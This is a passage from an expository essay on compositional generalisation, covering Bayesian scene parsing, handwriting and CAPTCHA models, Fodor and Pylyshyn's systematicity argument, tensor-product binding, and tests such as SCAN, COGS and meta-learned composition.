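On the right, P(parse) is the prior, and P(image | parse) is the likelihood, the probability that this arrangement would produce this image. The result is the posterior, the probability of the arrangement given the image. P(image) is the same for every parse, so a program that only compares parses can ignore it.

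The rule favours a plain E over an F with a loose stroke, although the two have equal likelihoods. Suppose that E and F are equally common, that one letter in 20 has a loose stroke near it, and that one such stroke in 1,000 has the right length and lies exactly at the letter's foot. The priors are then 0.5 × 0.95 for a plain E and 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.001 for an F with a stroke in that position, so the E is 19,000 times as probable.

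Since no program can score every parse, most make quick guesses and then check them. Suppose an image shows an upright with horizontal strokes at the top and middle, and a thick bar covering the place where an E would have its bottom stroke. Local pattern detectors find the strokes and the bar, and the program proposes an F behind a bar. The decoder renders this hypothesis, and the program compares the result with the image. If the rendered middle stroke is slightly too high, the program lowers it and renders again. It also tries larger changes, such as replacing the F with an E, and keeps those that raise the score.

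Yuille and Kersten (2006) recommend combining bottom-up processing, which starts from the image, with a top-down component that generates images from the model. But they stress that Bayesian inference does not strictly require analysis by synthesis.

In this example, replacing the F with an E makes no difference to the rendered image, because the bar covers the only stroke that distinguishes them. How much the missing stroke counts against E depends on the bar. Suppose again that the two letters are equally likely beforehand, and that a stroke with nothing in front of it goes missing 1% of the time, perhaps because the pen ran dry. If there is no bar and the lower stroke is absent, then:

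posterior of E = (0.5 × 0.01) ÷ (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 1%

If a bar covers the spot, no stroke would be visible there whether the letter is E or F. The likelihoods are equal, so the probability of E stays at 50%. The bar explains why no stroke is visible, so not seeing one is no longer evidence for F, an effect known as explaining away.

Context can then decide between E and F. If the neighbouring letters make E ten times as likely as F, the posterior probability of E is about 91% when the bar covers the spot. When nothing covers it, the probability is only 9%, because the visible gap outweighs the context. The network that labelled a monkey with a guitar as a human seems to have given context too much weight. In a parser with an accurate decoder, a clearly visible monkey face should outweigh the rarity of monkeys with guitars.

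### Learning a character from one example

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) tested this approach on handwriting in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. They had collected Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems that includes pen strokes as well as finished images. Their method, Bayesian program learning (BPL), represents each character as a small program for drawing it.

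To generate a new character, BPL picks a number of strokes and builds each one from a learned library of short pen movements, with each movement affecting the probability of the next. A stroke can begin independently of the earlier ones, or at the start, at the end or somewhere along one of them. Each run of the finished program produces a slightly different handwritten example of the character, with some wobble in the pen movements, a distortion of the whole character and a simulation of ink on paper.

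Lake and colleagues fitted the library and the probabilities to 30 alphabets and tested BPL on others. New characters are mostly new combinations of familiar movements, so this tests compositional generalisation on a small scale. Given an image, BPL uses fast bottom-up methods to propose programs for drawing it, then refines the most promising ones. To judge whether a second image shows the same character, it adjusts those programs to fit that image and calculates how well they account for it.

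In the main test, people and programs saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find another example of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Guessing would give an error rate of 95%. People had an error rate of 4.5% and BPL had 3.3%. A convolutional network, the leading type of network for recognising objects at the time, had 13.5%, and a version optimised for learning from one example had 8.0%.

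When BPL was limited to one stroke per character, it was still a generative model but could no longer combine strokes, and its error rate rose to 14.0%, slightly higher than the convolutional network's. So most of BPL's advantage depended on having parts to combine. With only five alphabets to learn from, the full version had error rates of 4.3% and 4.0% on two selections of alphabets, while the convolutional network's rose to 24.0% and 22.3%.

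The same programs could also produce new examples. Lake and colleagues showed judges sets of characters drawn by people and by BPL, and asked which set came from the machine. The judges were right 52% of the time, and only 3 of 48 did reliably better than chance. A different group of judges, who watched films of the characters being drawn, were right 59% of the time.

BPL had some help, because it learned from recorded pen strokes while the networks learned from images alone, and its designers built in the knowledge that pen movements produce characters. It did not capture some structure that people notice, such as parallel lines, symmetry and the optional crossbar in a 7. The comparison with networks is more than a decade old, so it is better evidence for the value of reusable strokes than for any limit on what networks can do.

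### Letters hidden behind other letters

CAPTCHAs keep automated programs out of websites by asking visitors to type distorted, often overlapping letters. George and colleagues (2017), in *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, solved them with the recursive cortical network. This generative model recognises letters, separates them from one another and works out what is hidden in a single process of inference.

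Vicarious, the company that developed the network, calls the structure built into it "scaffolding". The model assumes from the start that an object's contour is separate from its surface and that objects are separate from the background, so a letter's outline can remain recognisable when its texture or surroundings change. Yuille and Liu describe the inference as a version of the loop above. Detectors propose letters from their visible parts, and a top-down stage accepts or rejects them. That stage can attribute a missing piece of one letter to another letter covering it.

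Live Science reported accuracies from about 57% to nearly 67% on four kinds of CAPTCHA, and up to 90% when the researchers optimised the system for one style. The researchers considered a kind of CAPTCHA ineffective if a program could solve even 1% of its puzzles. Because one wrong character makes the whole answer wrong, solving 67% of six-character puzzles requires getting about 94% of the characters right, assuming errors are independent.

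George and colleagues report that the model outperformed deep neural networks on a benchmark for reading text in scenes, while being 300 times more data-efficient. Yuille and Liu presume that the networks did worse because they could not capture how such images arise. This is plausible, but the scores alone do not establish it. Letters also suit this kind of model unusually well, since there are few of them and their shapes are well known.

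### How people form concepts from parts

Zhou and colleagues studied how people learn new visual concepts, using "alien figures" made of one to three shapes joined along sides of equal length. They point out that everyday concepts combine parts in different ways. A bicycle's parts have a fixed layout, vehicles can combine wheels and motors more freely, and "a pair of" requires only two of the same thing, which can be almost anything.

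In each trial, participants saw the four shapes that figures could contain and studied one to six figures with the same name. They then judged whether each of 9 to 13 further figures belonged to the same category. The analysis excluded the 23 of 100 participants who failed attention checks.

The model in the study represents each concept as a program that generates every figure the concept allows. A grammar builds these programs from operations such as attaching one shape to another or rotating the result. Each grammar rule has a probability, and a program's prior is the product of the probabilities of the rules used to build it. Longer programs use more rules, so they tend to have lower priors.

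The likelihood favours narrow concepts. If a concept allows n figures, each example that fits it has a likelihood of 1/n. Suppose three examples fit both a concept with 4 possible figures and another with 40. The likelihoods are (1/4)³ and (1/40)³, so the examples favour the narrower concept by 1,000 to 1. A learner can therefore draw a fairly specific conclusion from a few positive examples, without anyone pointing out figures that don't belong.

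The model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.901 with people's judgments, where 1 is a perfect linear match. The correlation fell to 0.835 when Zhou and colleagues removed variables, which the programs need for rules such as "two copies of any shape". It fell to 0.810 when they removed concepts defined by the presence of a particular part. A model that compared the figures by image features from a neural network reached 0.577.

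But a simple model that compared written codes for the figures, listing their shapes, how they joined and their orientation, reached 0.813. Most of the improvement over the image-based model therefore came from being given the parts in advance, and the full model was given them too. The results are good evidence that people generalise in terms of parts and rules, but they don't explain how people find the parts in an image.

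The model also revealed some of people's strong assumptions. For example, they almost always treated a rotated figure as the same kind of thing, even when every example had the same orientation. When creating new figures, people did some things the model did not predict, such as choosing the part or orientation that would complete a set. To capture this behaviour, Zhou and colleagues developed a second model that still composes concepts from parts but uses neural networks for patterns that are hard to state as rules.

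### Writing a new model for each situation

Traditional Bayesian models can use only the variables their designers included, so a program for drawing characters can't help predict a canoe race. People, however, can take account of almost anything they hear. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) try to overcome this restriction by having a language model write a small generative model for each new situation. The situations are described in text rather than shown in images, but the system still has to infer the hidden causes of its observations.

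The texts report who beat whom in tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon tournaments. The questions are about how strong certain athletes are, how much effort they made in a particular match and who would win the next one. In the biathlon, shooting accuracy replaces effort.

The language model, Llama-3.1-70B, first translates the reported results and the questions into code. It then adds background knowledge, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists how the variables depend on one another. From this it writes a probabilistic program, which is a program that makes random choices. The computer runs the program many times with different strengths and efforts and discards every run whose results contradict the text. The remaining runs give the probability of each answer.

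Wong and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, the texts explained in detail how the variables were related, and in the second, they only named the variables. For the third, 20 people wrote remarks that introduced new considerations, and another 20 answered the questions. One remark was that an athlete called Ness had taken an energy drink, and the resulting program multiplied Ness's pulling strength by 1.3. For someone who had pulled a shoulder muscle, the program multiplied pulling strength by 0.7 from that match onwards.

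The programs' answers generally matched people's about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. Overall, they were also closer to people's answers than Llama's own answers were, whether or not Llama wrote out its reasoning first. The difference was greatest in the third experiment, where people had introduced the new variables, but in the biathlon the two methods matched people about equally well.

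Explaining away may account for some of the difference. A fast runner who loses once to a slow one may have made little effort that day, and a program with variables for both strength and effort can attribute the loss to effort. Llama on its own sometimes cancelled or reversed its ranking of two runners after a single surprising loss, despite the other evidence. This observation is tentative because it comes from reading through answers, not a systematic count.

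The study measured agreement with people, whose judgments were noisy and sometimes wrong. It also used a language model well behind the best of 2026. Wong and colleagues expected leading reasoning models to do better on their own but also to write better programs, and left that comparison to future work.

### Where the parts come from, and what the search costs

The main objection, which Yuille and Liu concede, is that compositional models are hard to learn, because a model must learn both the building blocks and the grammar, and even the nature of the grammar is debatable. The successful systems described above avoided much of this difficulty. BPL learned from recorded pen strokes, the recursive cortical network had its scaffolding, and the alien figures came with their shapes already identified. None had to learn from ordinary photographs which parts make up a kitchen or a street.

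Supporters can reply that a learner with a suitable framework can discover parts itself. Yuille and Liu cite a 2010 system that started with edges and learned a hierarchy of larger shapes without labels, although they call the success in this area limited. BPL also learned a useful library of pen movements from only five alphabets. Ebtekar and colleagues show with a counting argument that every learner needs some inductive bias, so it is fair to build in the distinction between an object and its background. But somebody still has to choose the framework, and one that suits handwriting may not suit images of kitchens.

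Yuille and Liu also quote the mathematician Stuart Geman's remark that "the world is compositional or God exists". The idea is that if the world did not consist of reusable parts, God would have had to wire human intelligence by hand. This is at most a reason to think that some learner can find the parts, not that present methods can.

The decoder raises a similar difficulty. In 2018, Yuille and Liu wrote that it was hard to define probability distributions over images, except in a few cases such as faces, letters and regular textures. They saw promise in computer graphics, which can roughly separate an object's appearance into geometry, texture and illumination, and in neural networks that generate images. Image generators have improved greatly since then, but a generator is useful for parsing only if its hidden description represents each object and its pose separately, and realistic pictures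 do not guarantee this.

Search takes a lot of computation even in small worlds. Zhou and colleagues ran a search of 300,000 steps for each set of alien figures, though no figure had more than three parts. Wong and colleagues collected only 500 samples per question in their third experiment, instead of 1,000, because discarding unsuitable runs took so long. If each reported result has a 50% chance of occurring in a run, independently of the others, then on average one run in 32 will match five results, and about one in a million will match twenty. Williams calls inference "perhaps the most challenging problem" for structured generative models.

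The usual remedy is to have a fast neural network propose parses, so that the generative model only has to check and refine a few. The result then depends on the proposals. If a network trained on penguins in snow never proposes a penguin in a desert, the generative model may never score that parse, however high the score would be. The risk is smaller if the network proposes parts instead of whole scenes, since a beak looks much the same against sand as against snow. But the network must still respond to the beak and not to its surroundings, and the mistakes with the monkey and the guitar show that networks trained on ordinary photographs don't always do this.

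Language models are another source of parts and rules, because they have learned from text about a very wide range of situations. In the tournament experiments, Llama could often rearrange the building blocks in its example programs to suit a new sport, but it struggled to invent new blocks. It had trouble with remarks such as "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4". Once Wong and colleagues gave it an example of how to represent the order of events, it could model what happened before, during and after an injury.

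## The case for symbolic structure, and the reply that composing can be learned

Bayesian program learning and the recursive cortical network could read new characters and overlapping letters because their designers gave them a format in which parts stay separate and rules combine them. An ordinary neural network has no such format. It consists of simple units joined by connections, and it stores what it learns in the numerical strengths of those connections, called weights. Connectionism is the view that human thinking works like this. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionism can't be the right theory of the mind because thoughts, like sentences, must have parts.

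### The argument from systematicity

Someone who memorises a phrase book may know how to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. She can learn any page without the others. Native speakers are never in this position with their own language. Fodor and Pylyshyn build their case on this observation, and they prefer it to the argument from productivity because a connectionist can deny that anyone's abilities are really unlimited. Their reasoning goes as follows:

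1. Whoever understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John".
2. Sentences made of parts would explain this. If "John" and "the girl" are parts of the same kind, a rule that allows one sentence allows the other. If each sentence were a single unbroken sign, understanding one would no more imply understanding the other than knowing "rabbit" implies knowing "tree".
3. To understand a sentence is to have the thought it expresses, so thoughts are systematic too.
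4. By the same reasoning as in step 2, the mental representations of the two thoughts must contain the same parts in different arrangements.
5. Nothing about a connectionist network requires its representations to have parts, so connectionism leaves the facts in step 1 unexplained.

The argument also depends on words meaning roughly the same thing wherever they occur. Idioms are an exception, but they support this assumption because they aren't systematic either. Knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket", and the idiomatic meaning doesn't carry over to structurally related sentences.

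Step 5 is easiest to see in a network of the kind some connectionists proposed at the time. Suppose it represents the thought that John loves the girl by switching on three units, labelled "John as lover", "loves" and "the girl as loved". To represent the thought that the girl loves John, it needs two different units alongside "loves", labelled "the girl as lover" and "John as loved". The labels share the word "John", but the units have nothing in common, so a network could easily have the units for the first thought without those for the second.

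Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the claim to animals. If only language users were systematic, there should be creatures that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but can never learn the reverse. They admit that this is an empirical question and offer only a bet that such animals are rare.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, reduce the argument to a language with four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. These could stand for "Ann sees Ann", "Ann sees Bill", "Bill sees Ann" and "Bill sees Bill". The simplest way to store this language is probably a lookup table with four entries, and a mind that used one would behave perfectly. But if every mind that speaks the language has all four sentences, a table doesn't explain why, because it could equally well hold any of the 15 non-empty collections of those sentences.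 A grammar with two names and one verb produces all four, and would need an extra rule to leave one out.

Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that a symbolic system could be rigged to have such a rule, for example by allowing only "a" to come first, but they reply that the rigged version is more complicated and would need some special motivation. That seems fair, but it weakens the argument. Symbols make systematicity the simplest option without guaranteeing it, so they explain it only if minds favour simple rules, which is itself an inductive bias.

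Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could carry out symbolic thinking, much as transistors carry out a computer's instructions. The theory of the mind would then still be symbolic, and the network would only be its hardware. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, poses this as a dilemma for connectionists. If they can't explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate, and if they explain it by building a language of thought out of units and connections, they have no alternative to the symbolic theory. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that the attack assumes connectionists do without structured representations, when several had already tried to build them.

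### Binding words to roles with multiplication

The best-known attempt is Paul Smolensky's, which began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), he wanted a network to represent a structure as a single pattern of activity without losing track of which part goes where. Most earlier networks gave each position its own group of units. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had seven groups for seven neighbouring letters. Smolensky thought this wasted the main strength of networks, which is that many units can share in representing many things.

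His method treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. Each role and each filler is a vector, or list of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, an operation called the tensor product. It then adds up the results for all the roles.

The phrases "boat house" and "house boat" contain the same two words, so they are a convenient test. Let "boat" be (2, 1) and "house" be (1, 3). The roles are first place, (0.6, 0.8), and second place, (0.8, −0.6). Then:

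"boat" in first place: (2 × 0.6, 2 × 0.8, 1 × 0.6, 1 × 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6, 0.6, 0.8)

"house" in second place: (1 × 0.8, 1 × −0.6, 3 × 0.8, 3 × −0.6) = (0.8, −0.6, 2.4, −1.8)

"boat house", the sum of the two: (2, 1, 3, −1)

The same procedure gives (2.2, −0.4, 2.6, 1.8) for "house boat", so the two phrases have different representations. If the network had simply added the word vectors, both phrases would have come out as (3, 4).

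The network can also recover the words from the sum. To find the word in first place, it takes each pair of numbers in the sum, multiplies the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, and adds the two products. The first pair gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the second gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1. Together these make (2, 1), which is "boat". The same steps with the numbers for second place give (1, 3), which is "house".

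This recovery is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles and have length one. Penn's lecture slides, *Tensor Product “Variable Binding” and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, list that condition for one way of training the network and a looser one, linear independence, for another. If a network has more roles than its vectors can keep apart, it will start to mix the fillers together. A bound pair can also serve as part of a larger structure, but each further binding multiplies the size of the representation. If fillers have 100 numbers and roles have 10, one binding takes 1,000 numbers, and binding the result to another role takes 10,000.

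In this scheme, "John" contributes the same vector whether he loves or is loved, unlike in the network with separate units for "John as lover" and "John as loved". Smolensky denied that he was merely implementing a symbolic system in a network, which he thought would be just as brittle as the symbolic system itself. He wanted the later processing to weigh many soft constraints at once instead of applying rules one by one. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) nevertheless reported that it was generally unclear whether his model or its rivals had met the challenge.

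Smolensky chose the roles and fillers himself, so the construction proves that a network can hold structured representations, but not that one would learn them. Researchers have since looked for such structure inside trained networks. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that Smolensky agreed with his opponents that systematicity follows almost automatically from using symbols but takes considerable ingenuity to get from a network.

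### Networks that knew "jump" but not "jump twice"

For thirty years, this debate relied largely on thought experiments. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced an experimental test called SCAN, in which a network learns to translate commands such as "walk twice" into actions such as WALK WALK. In one version, the training data show many verbs in combination with other words, but "jump" only by itself. The test commands then use "jump" in combinations such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". Anyone who knows "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice", so this version tests compositional generalisation almost in isolation.

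*Generalization without systematicity* (2018) found that the networks of the time could generalise, but not systematically. The newer transformer architecture, used in today's language models, did not solve the problem by itself. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a small transformer in the usual way. It made no errors on new commands of the kind it had practised, but its error rate was 99.27% on commands that combined "jump" with other words. In two other versions of the test, which left certain combinations with "right" out of training, the error rates were 51.13% and 100%.

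COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen released in 2020, uses sentences closer to ordinary English. The network translates them into logical formulas that represent who did what to whom. Kim's *Compositional Linguistic Generalization in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) divides the test cases into two groups. Lexical cases put a familiar word into a familiar structure where it has not appeared before. Structural cases require a new structure, such as a deeper nesting of phrases.

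The networks often got the structure of a sentence right but a name wrong. Given "Emma saw Lina", a network might produce the formula for Emma seeing Audrey. Kim found that a transformer did much better on lexical cases if it was also trained to translate sentences word by word, which rewards keeping to the words in the input. This extra training did not help with structural cases, which every network she tested failed.

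The figures from both tests are now out of date. Lake and Baroni's networks had about 1.4 million parameters and learned only from the test's own examples, so their failures are weak evidence about the language models of 2026. By 2023, the lexical cases in COGS had already become much easier, and an ordinarily trained transformer got 6.08% of them wrong. The early results still show that a network can perform perfectly on data like its training data and fail almost completely on a recombination that people find trivial. Fodor and Pylyshyn said their theory of the mind would have to rule out this pattern.

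### Training a network to combine

Lake and Baroni kept the transformer and changed its training, without adding symbolic machinery. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network on a long series of small learning tasks so that it becomes better at learning the next one.

Each task, or episode, has its own invented language. Four nonsense words stand for colours, and three stand for operations, such as repeating a colour. The network receives up to 14 study examples, which pair a string of words with a row of coloured circles, and a query that it has to translate. The meanings change from one episode to the next, so storing them in the weights would not help, and the network has to work out what each word means from the study examples. The crucial queries use a word that the study examples show only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN. Whenever the network fails to combine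 that word correctly, it adjusts its weights.

After 100,000 such episodes, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and tested the network on a new language, in which "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times. "Blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. The query "wif blicket dax kiki lug" therefore means blue, green, red, green.

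People took the same test, with the study examples in view throughout. The 25 participants whose results counted gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the correct answer was longer than any they had studied. In many of their wrong answers, they gave one circle for each word, as though the words for operations also stood for colours.

The most systematic network from ten training runs answered every query correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When it drew answers at random according to their probabilities, it was right 82.4% of the time, and 77.8% of the time on the longer answers. These rates are close to people's, which is less surprising given that Lake and Baroni trained the network to make mistakes. In a fifth of the training queries, the target answer was distorted in the ways people distort theirs.

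A more informative comparison is with the same transformer trained only on the 14 study examples. It got nothing right in any of ten runs, even though Lake and Baroni stopped training at the most favourable point. Training it first on all the episodes, but without giving it study examples, didn't raise its accuracy either. The architecture was the same, so the improvement must have come from training the model to read the examples and combine what they showed.

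The method also reduced errors on parts of the older tests. For SCAN, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of the verbs and directions between episodes, so that "jump" might mean WALK in one and LOOK in another. The error rate on new combinations with "jump" fell from 99.27% to 0.22%. For COGS, they shuffled the meanings of words within classes such as common nouns and proper nouns, and the error rate on lexical cases fell to 0.87%. The network still failed every time on SCAN commands with longer outputs than those in training, and on all three kinds of new structure in COGS.

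The network's inductive bias came from its training data. Someone had to decide which words were interchangeable, and a program had to generate episodes that rewarded the network for treating them that way. This gives the network less help than a hand-written grammar would, and leaves it to find its own way of combining words. But it works by making the new problem resemble the practice problems, as Lake and Baroni say. They expect the method to succeed when a new episode is similar to those in training, even if the query is not, and to fail when the episode is of an unfamiliar kind. Generalisation therefore still depends on which combinations the training covered, but at the level of whole languages rather than sentences.

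### Where the trained network fails

Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that the network does not behave systematically, and that even if it did, this would not explain systematicity. They tested the version that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers, which had performed best and had not been trained to imitate human errors.

They kept the study examples of the original test language, replaced its ten queries with 100 randomly generated ones, and ran each query with every assignment of words to colours. The network was right under every assignment for 51 queries, under some assignments for 24, and under none for 25. If the original ten had been a random sample from the same pool, the network would have had about a one in 800 chance of handling them all perfectly. The original queries were presumably easier than most, and Lake and Baroni had also picked the best of several training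 runs.

One query that shows the problem is "red surround blue after blue thrice", with English words standing in for the operations. The study examples show blue only by itself. "After" swaps its two sides, so the answer is three blues followed by red, blue, red. The network gave this answer under 46% of the assignments. In another 24%, it gave an answer that would be correct if "surround" applied to everything after it, which is not the intended reading. The remaining answers fitted no reading. At Lake's suggestion, Goodale and Mascarenhas also shuffled the study examples, and the share of correct answers rose to 64%. They count this as a further fault, because the order shouldn't matter.

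They compare this failure with the network's success on "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which was in the original test. They liken it to understanding "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but being baffled by the same sentence with other names. But the comparison is uneven, because the answer to the all-blue query is six blue circles however the words are grouped, and a network could get it right without understanding the order. The earlier success is therefore weaker evidence of understanding, which makes the new failure less surprising.

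Some of the 49 imperfect results may also be due to ambiguous queries. Lake and Baroni chose study examples that establish which operation comes first in their planned queries. A random query can combine operations in ways those examples don't settle, in which case more than one answer may be reasonable.

That does not explain the network's sensitivity to arbitrary labels. The choice of held-out colour makes no difference to the logic of a query, yet on "red surround blue after blue thrice" and its equivalents, accuracy was 62% when green was held out and 16% when yellow was. With shuffled examples, accuracy was still lowest for yellow, at 41%, compared with 76% for red.

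Goodale and Mascarenhas then replaced "repeat three times" with other numbers of repetitions. In training, every operation had produced between two and eight circles. The network could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or even once, which only means leaving it as it is. It failed even when the query was identical to a study example and it could have copied the answer. Within the range of two to eight, accuracy fell as the outputs got longer, in line with how rare they had been in training.

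They also trained new networks on different mixtures of rules. One network, trained without any four-output operations, could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although its training included both smaller and larger numbers. Another, trained on all lengths from two to eight equally often, had trouble generalising at all.

Lake and Baroni said in 2023 that their method does not automatically handle forms of generalisation the network has not practised, so the failure at nine repetitions confirms a limit they had stated. The failure at four repetitions counts more against the method, because a rule that falls between two familiar ones is hardly a new kind of problem. The failures on random queries count most against it, because those queries use the same language, words and operations as the test the network had passed.

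Nobody knows how people would do on the new queries. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that they would do better than the network, and it is hard to imagine an adult who can repeat a colour three or five times but not four. The human score on the random queries is not obvious, because people made mistakes on nearly a fifth of the original ten and some of the new ones are harder. Until someone tests people on the new queries, the results are clearer evidence against the claim that the network is perfectly systematic than against the claim that it is about as systematic as people.

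Lake and Baroni's network is also limited to a fixed list of eight nonsense words and six colours, and with its weights frozen it has no way to add a ninth word. Other kinds of meta-learning let a network keep adjusting its weights on a new task, so it can learn words that were not in its vocabulary. People learn new words all the time, and a system that parses scenes would likewise need a way to add a new kind of object.

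### Whether success would explain anything

Goodale and Mascarenhas maintain that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge would stand even if a later network passed every one of these tests, because the challenge was to explain why there are no minds that understand "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn took it for granted that a network could behave systematically if it implemented a symbolic system. A network that happens to handle both sentences doesn't explain why minds always do, just as the table that happens to contain all four sentences doesn't.

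A defender of Lake and Baroni could answer that the training is the explanation. If a learner constantly meets new words and has to combine them straight away, piecemeal solutions keep failing, and only a general way of combining words works. Lake and Baroni similarly suggest that children may get better at combining words through practice, although they say that their own procedure is not a realistic model of childhood.

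This would be a real explanation, and its prediction differs from the symbolic one. If systematicity comes from practice, there should be gaps where practice was missing, like the network's trouble with fours. If it comes from the format of thought, young children should have no such gaps even before they have practised much. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite work by Steven Pinker suggesting that children never go through a stage of treating noun phrases differently as subjects and as objects, whereas Lake and Baroni cite studies in which the ability to compose functions changes between infancy and preschool age. Both could be true, since a child might have the grammar of noun phrases early and still need practice with other kinds of combination.

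Someone who only wants to build a machine that copes with new configurations also needs to know why it succeeds on the combinations tested. A test covers only a few of the possible combinations, and without that explanation there is little reason to expect success on the rest. The results on Lake and Baroni's ten queries did not reveal the 25 on which the same kind of network always failed. A reader can inspect the rule in a symbolic program and see that it applies to every colour.

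### What these tests leave out

SCAN, COGS and the coloured circles share features that make them easier than many real problems. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, point out that a SCAN command already names the actions and their order, so the network only has to carry it out. The actions also hardly affect one another, so jumping twice is the same whatever the walker did before.

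Their alternative, TranSGrid, is a puzzle on a board of 36 digits. There are 86 distinct moves, each of which shifts a row or column along, swaps it with its neighbour, or rotates a block of four digits. The network receives a starting board and a target board and has to find moves that turn the first into the second. Any sequence that works counts as correct. Because the moves affect overlapping parts of the board, a later move can undo or hide the effect of an earlier one.

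Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers on 30 million puzzles with solutions of up to nine moves. The largest, with 88 million parameters, solved 79.6% of new puzzles generated in the same way as the training data. It solved 55.3% of a second collection, which included many puzzles designed to have moves that partly cancel one another. On the hardest third of this collection, with solutions of nine to twelve moves, it solved 15.8%, but most of those solutions were also longer than any in training. The middle third is a fairer test of recombination because its solutions had five to eight moves, within the range used in training. The network solved 54.3% of those puzzles.

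The researchers then made the puzzles more like SCAN. When the moves acted on separate parts of the board, the largest network's score rose from 55.3% to 78.4%, almost the level for ordinary new puzzles. In another version, they supplied every correct move except the last, and the score rose only to 65.3%. It came close to the ordinary level only when the network could give eight answers and needed just one to be right. The researchers concluded that either simplification removes the difficulty. Their results support this well for the first change but less well for the second. Supplying the moves also leaves the network only one move to produce, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake as well as less to infer.

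These networks were small and trained only on this puzzle, so their scores don't show what larger systems can do. But the criticism of the tests doesn't depend on those scores, and it applies especially to scenes. In TranSGrid, as in scene parsing, the network has to infer causes that can mask one another, although in TranSGrid every digit is visible and the possible moves are known in advance. A network could therefore score perfectly on SCAN and still be unable to infer an unfamiliar arrangement of familiar objects from an image.

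## The case for broad data and scale

The networks that did poorly on SCAN, COGS and TranSGrid were small, and each was trained on a single artificial task. Supporters of broad data think this explains most of the failures. They argue that if a network is trained on the same parts in enough different arrangements, representing the parts separately becomes the easiest way to predict the data. The network would then not need people to label its examples or build in rules for combining parts.

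### Training without labels

Self-supervised learning takes the correct answers from the data themselves. A language model reads the beginning of a text and predicts the next word, which is then checked against the text. A twenty-word sentence provides about twenty of these exercises, and nobody has to label them. For images, a program can hide some patches of a photograph and have the network fill them in. Another method uses captions that people have already put on the web. CLIP, a network that OpenAI released in 2021, learned to pick out each photograph's own caption from among many others. To classify a new photograph, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a penguin" and "a photo of a camel" and chooses the best match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the network has seen no labelled examples for that task.

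Taking text from web pages makes far larger image collections affordable. LAION-400M has about 400 million images with such text, more than 6,000 times as many images as CIFAR-10. The text is often poor, since website authors may write it only as a placeholder. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) checked several of these collections for pairs whose image and caption shared no recognised concept. Such pairs made up 5% of LAION-400M and 36% of YFCC-15M.

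Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, supports self-supervision but thinks that predicting pixels is a poor way to train a network. Nobody can predict the position of every leaf on a tree, and a network trained to do so will use much of its capacity on details that don't matter. Since 2022 he has promoted the joint-embedding predictive architecture. One encoder produces a description of the visible part of an image, another produces a description of the hidden part, and the network learns to predict the second description from the first without generating the hidden pixels. This would be trivial if the encoders produced the same description for every input, so the training has to prevent that. LeCun agrees with supporters of generative models that a machine needs a model of the world, but he denies that the model has to reconstruct images.

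### From many contexts to separate parts

If every penguin in the training data stands in snow, a single feature for "penguin in snow" predicts the captions as well as separate features for penguins and snow would. If penguins also appear in zoos, on beaches and on coffee mugs, the single feature causes errors, and the network does better with one feature for the bird and others for its surroundings. Separate features also let the network represent 20 animals and 20 backgrounds with 40 features, instead of the 400 it would need for every pairing.

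*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports that robots trained with a larger vocabulary were better at following new commands. Each command combined a verb, an adjective and a noun, and training always covered a third of the possible combinations. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, the robots succeeded on 85.1% of the commands left out of training. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, they succeeded on 29%. Each verb appeared in about ten training commands in the larger set and about four in the smaller one. But the larger set also had more training commands in total, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. For images, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) attributes better generalisation to variety.

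Text provides similar evidence. Linzen describes a study that compared text generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with its training text. GPT-2 formed new words by the rules of English and used them where they fitted the sentence. It also used a verb in the active voice even though that verb appeared only in the passive in its training text.

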